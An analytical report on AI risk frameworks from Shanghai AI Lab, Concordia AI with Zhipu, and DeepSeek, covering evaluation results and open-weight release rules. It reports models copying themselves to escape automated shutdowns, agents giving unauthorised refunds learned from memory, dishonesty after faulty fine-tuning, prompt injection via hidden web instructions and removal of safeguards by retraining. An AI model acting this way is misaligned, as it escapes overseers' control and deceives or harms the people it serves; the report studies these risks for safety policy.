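The Lab considered laboratory troubleshooting important because failed experiments are often the main obstacle to building a biological weapon. Experts it cited expect this kind of help to make a significant difference to novices, skilled individuals and small groups. But the Lab's summary gives protocol troubleshooting the same risk rating as the two cyber tasks, and a lower one than hazardous biological knowledge. This low rating is hard to reconcile with the Lab's text, which describes scores above the expert level as a possible "concerning threshold crossing".

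The expert comparison is not proof of danger, because the protocols come from ordinary biology and a person who knows what went wrong still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The Lab acknowledged that the most direct test would be a human uplift study, in which researchers compare what people can do with and without a model. It used automated tests as a cheaper substitute that could help a developer decide when a fuller study was necessary.

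Some of those tests may also have underestimated the models. Four of the six question sets that the Lab took from a larger biology benchmark are designed for models that can use external tools, but the Lab ran them without any. It did not test autonomous biological research or the combination of language models with specialised biological software, because no standard tests existed.

Version 1.5 doesn't show whether the models had reached the yellow zone, because the Lab updated neither the biological and chemical tests nor the collusion test. The Lab gives no reason for leaving them out.

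### Newer models and harder cyber tests

For version 1.5, the Lab selected 13 models available by the end of January 2026. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and eight Chinese models, among them Zhipu's GLM-4.7, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Most experiments used only some of these models.

The Lab expanded PACEbench from 15 to 32 environments and gave more weight to attacks on several computers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best open-weight model was GLM-4.7, at 0.166. The test was harder than in 2025, so the lower top score does not mean that the models had become less capable. The old yellow line of 0.5 also no longer represents the same level of ability, and the Lab did not set a new one.

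The Lab wrote that no model got past any of the three firewalls in the new test, but its results table lists one success each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. The written claim closely resembles a sentence in the first edition, so the Lab may have failed to update it. The overall scores include the firewall successes, and without its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score about 0.27. The discrepancy matters because it bears on whether models can defeat a maintained defence.

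### Persuasion between models

In the new persuasion experiments, ten models tried to influence another model instead of a person. In the first experiment, they tried to reverse its attitude, and their success rates ranged from 82.2 to 98.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rates, and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 had the lowest. In the second, they tried to manipulate its vote. Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest success rate, at 94.4 per cent, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 65.3 per cent.

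A ranking that changes this much between two related tasks is a poor basis for deciding which model is too persuasive. The success rates also depend partly on the models being persuaded. The Lab attributed the rates to language models' tendency to comply with whoever is talking to them, which developers encourage by training models to please users. Version 1.5 therefore provides better evidence about the risk of letting AI agents negotiate with one another than about the risk to voters.

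### Dishonesty from a little bad data

The Lab next examined "emergent misalignment", in which a model learns a fault from narrow training material and then misbehaves in unrelated situations. It fine-tuned four open-weight models on mathematics, code and medical answers that contained errors. The models became more dishonest on questions unrelated to those subjects. Subtle errors often did as much harm as severe ones.

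In a follow-up experiment, the Lab fine-tuned models on a clean set of general instructions mixed with faulty medical answers. Even when only 1 per cent of the samples were faulty, dishonesty was about 30 percentage points higher than in the original model for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and about 24 points higher for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. Because the comparison was with the original models, the fine-tuning itself, rather than the faulty answers, may have caused part of these increases. The experiment also covers only one way dishonesty might arise, and the Lab cautioned that other subjects and training methods could produce different results.

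User feedback had a similar effect. When the Lab trained models on conversations that biased users had rated highly, the models became less honest than those trained on the preferences of normal users. The users were simulated, which made the comparison cleaner but may have left out much of the inconsistency of real people.

### Agents that change their own memory and tools

Some AI agents save records of earlier tasks and consult them later. The Lab tested whether agents could pick up bad habits this way, a process it calls "misevolution". For example, a customer-service agent that once gave a refund without permission and received a good rating might find that record the next time a customer complains and give another unauthorised refund.

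The Lab gave 11 models 40 such cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the answers. In customer service, ten of the models gave no unsafe answers without the saved records, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several others gave unsafe answers every time when they had them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any field, with or without the records. The effects are large, but the samples are small. The percentages suggest ten cases per field, so a single answer can change a result by 10 points.

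The Lab also tested agents that build or download their own software. The agents reused unsafe tools in 24 to 56 per cent of 25 cases. They failed to refuse online code with a malicious addition in 82 to 95 per cent of 371 cases.

A separate experiment was more encouraging. OpenClaw is free software for running an AI agent on one's own computer, and Moltbook is a social network for such agents. The Lab let agents use Moltbook for 48 hours and rewrite the file that governs their behaviour. It then gave four models the file that one MiniMax-M2.1 agent had rewritten, and exposed them to 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 53 to 33 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and also fell for the other three models.

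The agents probably improved because of what they had been reading on Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts were about safety awareness. The experiment gives little reason to expect the same improvement on a forum where agents mostly exchange bad advice.

### Copying under threat of shutdown

Version 1.5 tests self-replication in a new scenario, using the same 21 model variants as in July 2025. Each model ran as an online service on a group of connected machines, while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources. The Lab instructed the model to keep the service available. Adding copies to the existing installation helped only briefly, because the process shut those down too. To succeed, the model had to create a separate installation that the process did not control.

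Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, did this in 70 per cent of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 per cent. Many others kept adding copies in the wrong place. Mistral's model launched extra copies in every run and never escaped the shutdowns. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most wasteful and launched too many copies in 80 per cent of runs.

Obedience is a simpler explanation for the successful runs than self-preservation, which is how the Lab described them. The instructions told the model to take "appropriate measures" against a falling number of copies, and the Lab counted a new installation as completing the task. An obedient model with no interest in its own survival would do the same. In the successful run that the Lab reproduces, the model started its copy from a ready-made software package on the same group of machines, which is much easier than moving its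 own weights to an outsider's computer. The test is better evidence that an agent may exceed sensible limits in pursuit of an ordinary goal than that it would try to escape.

### How well the remedies worked

Version 1.5 also tests remedies in four of its five areas, with self-replication the exception.

| Problem | Remedy | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in web software | One model attacks and another repairs, in turn | Cooperating models broke the service in up to 60% of cases | 90% of cases repaired after five rounds, with no broken services |
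| Models that others can persuade | Training on 9,566 records of human behaviour | Average opinion shift of 3.56 (Qwen2.5-7B) and 3.29 (Qwen2.5-32B) | 1.34 and 1.68 |
| Dishonesty from faulty medical data | Cut faulty samples from 50% to 1% | Largest increase in dishonesty | Smaller increase, but still about 30 points for Qwen3-235B |
| Unsafe habits from memory | Safety reminder in the instructions | GPT-5.2 unsafe in 100% of sales and service cases | 0% in sales, 100% in service |
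| Malicious online code | Safety reminder in the instructions | Not refused in 95% of cases by Gemini 3 Pro and 88% by Kimi K2 | 3% and 87% |

The Lab reports that persuasion training produced a 62 per cent reduction for the smaller Qwen model. However, the eight individual results it lists average 3.33 before training, not 3.56, which would make the reduction about 60 per cent. The improvement is substantial either way, and the Lab found no loss of general ability.

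However, this training protects only the model being persuaded. It does not protect people from persuasion or make the persuading model less capable. The software repairs likewise protect the target of an attack. They could make the deployment environment safer if many website owners used them, but a developer could not cite them as evidence that its own model had become less able to attack.

The Lab concluded that safety reminders provide only superficial protection. This fits the memory results, where most unsafe answers in service and medicine remained, but not all the malicious code results. There, the reminder almost eliminated the problem for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made hardly any difference for Kimi K2. A developer would have to test the reminder on its own model before relying on it.

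### Weak attempts and stand-in tasks

The Lab acknowledged that its tests may bring out less ability than a determined attacker would. In the 2025 CyBench test, for example, each model got one attempt at each puzzle, whereas a criminal could try many times. The Lab also tested the closed models through their developers' APIs, so the results may reflect safeguards that the framework tells assessors to disregard.

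Grok 4 scored 0.012 on the expanded PACEbench, far below the much smaller Seed-OSS-36B, which scored 0.075. It seems unlikely that Grok 4 was so much worse at hacking. It may have refused the tasks or had trouble with the testing software, but the Lab offers no explanation. Under the 2025 formula, either problem would give the model an excellent safety score.

Most of the tasks are also stand-ins for the harm the red lines describe. The Lab warned that its benchmarks may not match the help a real attacker would get, and that one-off tests miss the effect of assistance over a long period. The first edition did not test malware writing or advanced social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, because the Lab lacked time and resources. These gaps suggest that the cyber results understate the risk. The self-replication results may overstate the risk, because the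 model's instructions rewarded copying.

### Setting the lines and grading against them

Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, chose the tests, set the yellow lines and decided which models had crossed them. None of the tested models was its own, so it had no product to protect, but it did have an interest in showing that its framework worked. Concordia AI was not independent either, because it collaborated on the first edition, which contains the biological and chemical tests.

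Other researchers created CyBench and BioLP-Bench, which makes the raw scores easier to trust. Anyone with suitable computers can download DeepSeek-R1 and check whether it solves about 10 of the 40 CyBench puzzles. But repeating the test would not show whether 16 solved puzzles is a safe limit, because that depends on a judgement about real attacks that the Lab has not set out.

The problem is greater in version 1.5. The Lab concluded that current risks were "manageable", the word the framework uses for the green zone, but it did not compare the new scores with any yellow line. Readers cannot tell how much worse the scores would have had to be to change the Lab's conclusion.

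## How do Concordia AI and Zhipu adapt the framework to open-weight models?

Concordia AI and Zhipu keep the six stages and the red and yellow lines of Framework 2.0, but ask for more caution before release because a developer can do little afterwards. They recommend that a developer treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one, and judge it by what a skilled team could modify it to do. They also add a fourth factor, society's ability to withstand the harm, and replace full release with restricted or staged release for models in the yellow zone. Their framework contains no numerical thresholds.

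### What a developer gives up on release

Anybody running their own copy of a model bypasses Framework 2.0's user checks, filters and deployment oversight. The developer also can't correct a mistake in that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI restored the previous version of its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluation showed that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. But it had no way to recall downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

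Tse and colleagues add some less obvious problems. The developer of a closed model can watermark its output, but users of an open-weight model can remove the watermark, which makes large-scale disinformation harder to trace. Further training can also weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident, so a hospital that adapts a model using harmless data might make it less safe without knowing. If the developer later fixes a flaw, only users who install the new version benefit.

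### Why the threshold moves down

These losses support a lower threshold for open-weight models. In a closed service, access controls reduce the risk, so the developer can tolerate a more capable model. An open-weight model will run in settings the developer did not choose, and more people can modify it. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability safely below the threshold in a closed model can cross it in an open-weight one.

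Concordia AI and Zhipu distinguish four tiers of actor. Ordinary users don't modify the weights and rely on published tricks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers have a single server and free software for retraining or editing a model. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of an AI developer.

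The tiers matter most in combination, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. In the conference talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000.

Tse and colleagues acknowledge, however, that running and retraining a frontier model takes substantial computing power and expertise, and that misuse of these models is therefore concentrated among well-resourced actors. This weakens their scenario in which ordinary users download an unsafe version and run it directly. Such users would probably need someone else to host the altered model or produce a smaller one.

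Tse and colleagues suggest that developers might raise the threshold again as outside researchers find and fix more of the threats. They do not estimate how much developers should lower or raise it.

### Capability as deployed and capability extracted

A developer that tests an open-weight model only in its released form may badly underestimate what it can do. Tse and colleagues therefore call for worst-case testing, in which testers modify the model as an attacker might, for example by retraining it, editing its weights or altering its internal activity. They then measure the most it can do in a dangerous field. Outside auditors need full access to the weights for the same reason.

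Suppose a chatbot completes 4 of 100 simulated cyberattacks, mostly because it refuses to attempt the others. A skilled team then trains away the refusals and gives the model better tools, and it completes 30. If the developer's threshold is 40 attacks for a closed model and 25 for an open one, the closed service is below its threshold, but an open release would exceed the threshold for open models.

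Both adjustments affect this result. If the developer had tested only the chatbot, it would have recorded a 4 and published the weights, even with the lower threshold. It would also have published them if it had tested the modified model against the closed-model threshold of 40.

This approach could count the same weakness twice, however. The jump from 4 to 30 already includes the loss of the refusals, so the cut from 40 to 25 should cover only the remaining weaknesses, such as the lack of monitoring and the inability to recall the model. Tse and colleagues do not separate these effects. They tell developers to measure what an attacker could extract, but then define the lower threshold by capability "as-released".

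They are also lenient on closed models, which they would let developers assess with refusals and monitoring in place. But their own definition of enabling capability, which matches the Shanghai framework's, excludes additional safeguards. Under that definition, the developer of the closed chatbot should record a figure closer to 30 than to 4.

Real tests show that the gap can also be small. The American developer Thinking Machines tested its open-weight model Inkling in its normal form and again after training it to comply with harmful requests. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the altered version gave no new uplift on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks, and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. An attacker with more time or money than the testers might get further, so even careful tests of this kind may not give the upper bound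 on the danger that Tse and colleagues describe.

Few developers do this much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation practices, and most met none.

Tse and colleagues want this work to begin before training. They cite evidence that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models grow, so a developer should estimate that gap when choosing the size of the next model. They also recommend new tests after any material change to a model's training data, training methods, tools or the way it reaches users.

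### How much harm can society absorb?

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Tse and colleagues' examples include teaching the public to recognise misinformation, using AI to detect cyberattacks, and requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. They add resilience (R) to the three existing factors: deployment environment (E), threat source (T) and enabling capability (C). E, T and C determine how much risk a release creates, and a model crosses the threshold when that risk is greater than R can absorb.

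One could write the rule as exposure(E, T, C) > R, but nobody can calculate it because Tse and colleagues give no units for either side. Under the rule, the same model can be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable next year, for instance if software companies use the interval to repair the flaws that the model is good at finding.

The rule is harder to apply across borders. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a published model reaches every society at once. A country with well-funded hospitals and strict checks on DNA orders may be able to absorb a release that another cannot. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country that the harm could plausibly reach, which may be able to absorb very little. Considering only the developer's home country would be easier but would leave out many of the people at risk.

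Openness can increase resilience, because defenders can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI considers this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

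Papadatos's objection is strongest for organisations that update slowly, including many that run essential services. Tse and colleagues partly concede the point, because they expect open release to lower the net risk only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain new capabilities. They don't say how a developer should establish this before releasing a model.

### From three zones to a release decision

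The adapted framework keeps the three zones but changes the options in the yellow zone, because the developer can no longer supervise a model once it is released without restrictions. The table lists the options that Tse and colleagues give for each zone.

| Zone | Condition | Release decision | What else the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if others remove the safeguards | Publish the full weights | Document the model and follow its effects through available feedback |
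| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protection from both the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages | Give vetted researchers access, approve particular uses, or host the model while considering whether to publish |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release | Reassess the model |

A developer that discovers only after publication that its model belongs in the red zone has to rely on others to limit the damage. Hosting sites can remove copies from public view and check who downloads the rest. Tse and colleagues see these platforms as one of the main remaining points of control, though the original restrictions on use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

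Staged release means widening access step by step. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposed a tiered approach to open weights, in which a model's openness would depend on demonstrated safety and context. Tse and colleagues cite Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as a recent example of staged release.

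Thinking Machines explains what each stage can contribute. Early access through an API lets defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the model. Hosted fine-tuning then lets people train the model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights and can cut off abusers. Vetted researchers can examine the model's internals, and monitored public access shows how people try to misuse it. The developer may then publish the weights, but only if the evidence supports it.

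Waiting does not make a model less capable, so a delay helps only if society becomes better prepared, the developer changes the model, or the developer learns from the stages that the original estimate was too pessimistic. A consistent reading of the zone table therefore requires a yellow-zone model to qualify as green before its developer publishes the full weights. Tse and colleagues do not state this rule, but without it a developer could publish on the planned date regardless of what it had learned in the meantime.

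### Which safeguards survive publication?

Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data the most promising safeguard, because users cannot simply reactivate knowledge the model never learned. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. However, a user can give such a model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a collection of documents.

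Casper and colleagues report more mixed results, although some of them helped to develop data filtering. It has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but an attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best for removing a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. One filtering method used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

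Filtering is particularly difficult for cybersecurity, because attacking a system and defending it require overlapping knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Biology may be easier because, as Thinking Machines suggests, some of the dangerous knowledge comes from specific experimental findings that a model would struggle to work out for itself. A developer could therefore reasonably rely on filtering for biological risk but still need another defence for cyber risk.

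The alternatives are weaker. "Unlearning" tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but Tse and colleagues report that researchers have defeated it by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Separate programs that screen requests and answers can prevent accidents and discourage misuse by unskilled users, but anyone with the weights can turn them off. Encryption that would let only authorised users run or modify a model remains untested at the scale of frontier models. Developers could also train dangerous capabilities into separate modules and withhold those at release, but researchers have shown this only in small models.

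Tests can also make a safeguard look more durable than it is. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assign more uncertainty to their risk estimates for open-weight models. This supports a larger margin of safety, but developers still decide how large it should be.

### A lower limit without a number

Tse and colleagues have a reasonable case for not setting numerical thresholds. No one had yet worked out thresholds specifically for open-weight models, and under the resilience rule the right number would vary by place and over time. There is also little scientific agreement to build on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), co-authored by Brian Tse, lists how to determine acceptable risk among the unsolved issues.

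The objection is that "lower" means little without a starting point. One developer could claim to have reduced its thresholds for open release by 5 per cent and another by half, and an outsider could not say that either had departed from the framework. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release. A stated maximum risk, as in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, would provide that starting point.

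Even a rough figure for acceptable risk would help. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a limit on risk can help a developer choose a limit on capability, which is easier to measure.

The rule on repeat testing is even easier to quantify. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues refer only to a "material change", which a developer in a hurry can interpret narrowly.

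### Why leave out loss of control?

Tse and colleagues include misuse and accidents among the risks of open release but deliberately omit loss of control and systemic risks, because they see "no substantial evidence" that publishing a model's weights makes these risks worse than keeping it closed. They promise to add them if such evidence appears. The thresholds section and a note to the zone table still cover loss of control, through the red lines adopted from Framework 2.0. A developer should therefore suspend the release of a model that crosses the loss-of-control line, but the framework does not explain how openness affects the danger.

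Their position has some merit. Keeping the weights private does not fully protect against a model that can cause harm before release, and open weights let independent researchers examine a model's internals for signs of deception.

But loss of control depends partly on whether people can stop the system, and nobody can shut down every copy of a published model, whereas the developer of a closed one can shut down its service. The risk can also grow after release. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, open-weight models became more dishonest after further training on data with a few faulty answers, a mistake any user could make. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that a flaw such as the ability to game monitoring could spread from one open model to the many products built on it.

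None of this measures how much openness increases the risk, so Tse and colleagues may well be right about the evidence. But that is a poor reason to leave the risk out of a framework for irreversible decisions, because the missing evidence might come from a model that nobody can withdraw. They respond to uncertainty about misuse with a larger margin of safety, and they could have done the same here. The necessary tests already exist. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines had the testing organisation Apollo Research look for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

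### Small risks that add up

Tse and colleagues support marginal risk analysis because a model that only offers what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere adds little danger, and because they do not want to burden the open-source community. They base the level of scrutiny on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at the same level needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below it needs only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry.

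The best closed models are a questionable baseline for judging open-weight models, because filters and user checks can limit criminals' access to a closed model in ways that don't apply to a free download. An open-weight model could be well below the closed frontier and still be far more dangerous than any other model available for download. Thinking Machines compared Inkling mainly with existing open-weight models, which is closer to the choice an attacker faces. But it called the finding that a model does not extend the frontier "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use.

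The frontier against which models are compared also advances. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind it. If that lag holds steady, open models could remain in the lightly tested group indefinitely, while each year gaining abilities that closed developers had recently considered dangerous enough to guard.

Tse and colleagues recognise the danger of "risk creep", in which small increases in risk add up over successive releases. Suppose, with invented figures, that an amateur attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success with existing tools, and that each new release raises this chance by a quarter. The first release raises it to 1.25 per cent, which hardly seems a reason to withhold the model. After eight releases, the chance is about 6 per cent, even though no developer has raised it by a larger proportion than the one before.

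Concordia AI and Zhipu say developers should periodically review whether the overall trend has changed the appropriate threshold. They do not say how often, or suggest a fixed date from which to measure the total change. The red lines offer some protection because they describe unacceptable outcomes and do not change in response to competitors. But a developer that has done only a simplified evaluation is less likely to notice that its model has crossed one.

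Zhipu has a direct interest in which models a new release is compared with. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. A release like that could qualify for moderate or light scrutiny if compared with the best closed models, but it would be the new frontier if compared with models people could already download.

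## When would DeepSeek withhold a model from download?

DeepSeek would withhold a model's weights if the model matched or beat the world's leading models in a dangerous area, such as cyberattacks, and the company could not show that the remaining risk stayed safely below a red line. It would also withhold any model whose remaining risk it judged unacceptable, and DeepSeek makes both judgements itself.

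DeepSeek put a 12-page summary of the policy on its website on the evening of 3 December 2026. The file was gone from the site's transparency page a day later, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), a news report based on copies saved by social media users. Guancha gives no reason for the removal. Outsiders now have no official text to hold the company to, though removing the summary does not cancel the internal rules behind it.

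Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not said it will withhold any particular model. The summary opens by restating the company's commitment to open weights, on the grounds that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and make users less dependent on a single provider.

### The four risk areas

DeepSeek tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The cyber tests check whether a model can carry out large-scale attacks. The chemical and biological tests check whether it makes chemical or biological weapons easier to design, obtain, spread or use. Harmful manipulation covers persuading or deceiving large populations and swaying individual decision-makers whose choices have major consequences. For loss of control, DeepSeek looks at whether a system's goals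 could drift.

DeepSeek tests every model it is considering releasing for download for loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI and Zhipu left these risks out of their analysis of open release.

In each area, DeepSeek asks first what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level (Cheng 程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu 刘, 2026) gives the example of deception, where DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to.

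That distinction is worth less for a download than for a hosted model, because anybody with the weights can train a model's reluctance away.

### What each level requires

DeepSeek then compares the model with two groups of existing models, which it calls reference sets. One contains open-weight models and the other frontier models, which Liu describes as those available through controlled channels. The comparison puts the model at level L1, L2 or L3.

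| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do | Can it publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Carry out the routine safety evaluation | Yes |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the model against the red lines, apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release and obtain the ethics committee's approval | Yes, if it meets these conditions |
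| L3 | At or above the frontier | Analyse the model against the red lines and obtain the committee's approval | No, unless it has documented a margin of safety |

DeepSeek assigns levels separately for each area, so a model can be L1 for biology and L3 for cyber. Exame notes that a model may trail the leaders in general rankings and still have a worrying ability in one field. Because the weights come as a single package, DeepSeek can't release a model's biology abilities and withhold its cyber abilities, so in practice the strictest level has to determine whether the model can be downloaded.

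For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. Few safeguards do, but Cheng reports that DeepSeek uses one of them, filtering its training data.

The new ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. All the regular members come from inside the company. The committee approves releases, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* confirms that the approval requirement covers both L2 and L3. The committee also receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and reviews major changes to the policy.

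By default, DeepSeek does not release an L3 model. To make an exception, it must find a margin of safety, a gap between the risk that remains after safeguards and the red line, and record it internally. For example, the red line might be a model that lets an unskilled attacker shut down a power grid, and testers might find that the candidate can guide such a person through most of the attack but always fails at the last stage. One reviewer might consider that margin comfortable, while another might expect better tools to close it within weeks. Cheng lists measuring this margin among the problems that the whole industry has yet to solve.

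If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Withholding one version may therefore be temporary, and DeepSeek may eventually release a model with the same name but fewer capabilities.

### Why approval for the API does not cover the weights

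DeepSeek assesses each model separately for its two release channels, downloadable weights and the company's own website and API. Each channel needs its own approval, so paying customers could have access to a model on DeepSeek's servers that nobody outside the company can download.

DeepSeek tests models it is considering releasing for download with the service-level protections switched off. This is closer to how others will run them, because the download does not include the filters on DeepSeek's servers. A test of the finished service therefore reveals little about the risk of releasing the weights.

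Testing a model with its filters off is still less demanding than testing it after retraining, which Concordia AI and Zhipu recommend, because switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals intact.

### What the red lines rest on

DeepSeek takes its red lines from Framework 2.0. Guancha reports that DeepSeek has five red lines across the four areas and also uses the framework's E-T-C analysis. The fifth line probably comes from treating chemical and biological weapons separately.

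DeepSeek acknowledges that it bases these lines mainly on expert judgement in frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion, according to the Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. This fairly describes the state of the field, but it also means that DeepSeek's experts could move a line without contradicting the policy.

The policy's red lines describe harm that would be unacceptable whatever other companies do. In this respect, they resemble the capability thresholds that METR identifies in Western policies. The levels L1 to L3 describe a model's position relative to its competitors and determine how closely DeepSeek examines the model against the red lines. The policy does not require a red-line analysis at L1.

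### How a model can drop a level without changing

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that completes 55 of 100 simulated cyberattacks, while the strongest open-weight model completes 50 and the best closed model completes 80. DeepSeek's model is L2, so the company starts a red-line analysis and prepares a case for the ethics committee. Before it finishes, a rival releases an open-weight model that completes 60. DeepSeek's model is now L1 because it no longer outperforms the strongest open-weight model. The company can drop the analysis, skip the committee and publish the model after a routine evaluation.

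The case for allowing release is the marginal-risk argument, which Concordia AI and Zhipu also accept. Criminals can already download the rival's model, which is better for their purposes, so keeping DeepSeek's model private would protect few people and would deprive researchers and defenders of a useful tool.

This argument is reasonable, but it treats the two models as interchangeable. The rival's model might need a rack of expensive processors while DeepSeek's runs on a single machine, which would let many more people misuse it. Or the rival's model might be better at finding software flaws and DeepSeek's at writing deceptive emails. Average scores of 55 and 60 would not show these differences. DeepSeek could address this by assessing what a release adds for each type of attacker, as well as which model scores higher.

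The more serious objection is a form of risk creep, in which the least cautious developer sets the score below which everyone else can stop examining their models closely. That score can only rise, because nobody can recall published weights. Once the rival has published a model that scores 60, every later model that scores 59 is L1. If another developer then publishes one that scores 70, every later model that scores 69 is L1 too.

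DeepSeek's rules limit how its own releases can raise the highest capability available to the public. An L1 model is by definition weaker than something already available, so a company that published only L1 models would never raise that level. To raise it, DeepSeek has to publish an L2 or L3 model, and both require a comparison with red lines that stay fixed as competitors release stronger models. The level therefore rises through releases that pass this analysis, or through developers with no such policy. If the red-line analysis is good, it should block further releases before the danger becomes severe, but developers without such a policy could still raise the level whatever DeepSeek does.

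The policy's weak point arises when another developer publishes a model that crosses a red line. If DeepSeek's next model is slightly less capable than that one, it counts as L1, and the policy exempts it from the one analysis designed to detect whether it crosses the line too. DeepSeek's general rule against unacceptable risk still applies, but a routine evaluation is less likely to reveal that the model breaks it.

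Cheng mentions one provision that could help. When DeepSeek estimates a risk, it records the severity, likelihood and uncertainty, along with the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. The cumulative figure could reveal risk ratcheting up from one release to the next. The record would become a limit if DeepSeek counted from a fixed date and set a maximum for the total.

The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves, and the marginal-risk argument is much weaker at this boundary. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that completes 82 attacks when the best closed model completes 80, which makes DeepSeek's model L3. If an American company then launches a closed model that completes 90, DeepSeek's model drops to L2, where the presumption against release no longer applies. But criminals gain very little from the launch, because they can use the new model only through its developer's filters and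 account checks. The best model they can download still completes 60 attacks, and publishing DeepSeek's weights would raise that to 82.

There is still a case for relaxing the rule, because defenders may use the stronger closed model to find and repair flaws before criminals have anything comparable. But that takes time, and the level changes on the day the closed model launches. A more cautious rule would keep a model at L3 until defenders had had several months to use the closed one.

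Relative levels can also be too strict. If no existing model were any good at a dangerous task, the best of them would still be L3, and DeepSeek would have to document a margin below a red line that no model was close to reaching. Being too strict is better than being too lenient, because it only creates some paperwork for the company and does no harm to anyone else.

### How close are current models to L3?

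Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 results for DeepSeek-R1 show that the answer depends heavily on the test. R1 narrowly beat the closed models tested on the Lab's hacking puzzles, so it would have been L3 in cyber by that measure. The Lab nevertheless put it in the green zone. On the Lab's simulated attacks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first, R1 would have been below L3. The Lab also left out some of the most capable closed models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4, and R1 was probably never at the frontier of hacking ability.

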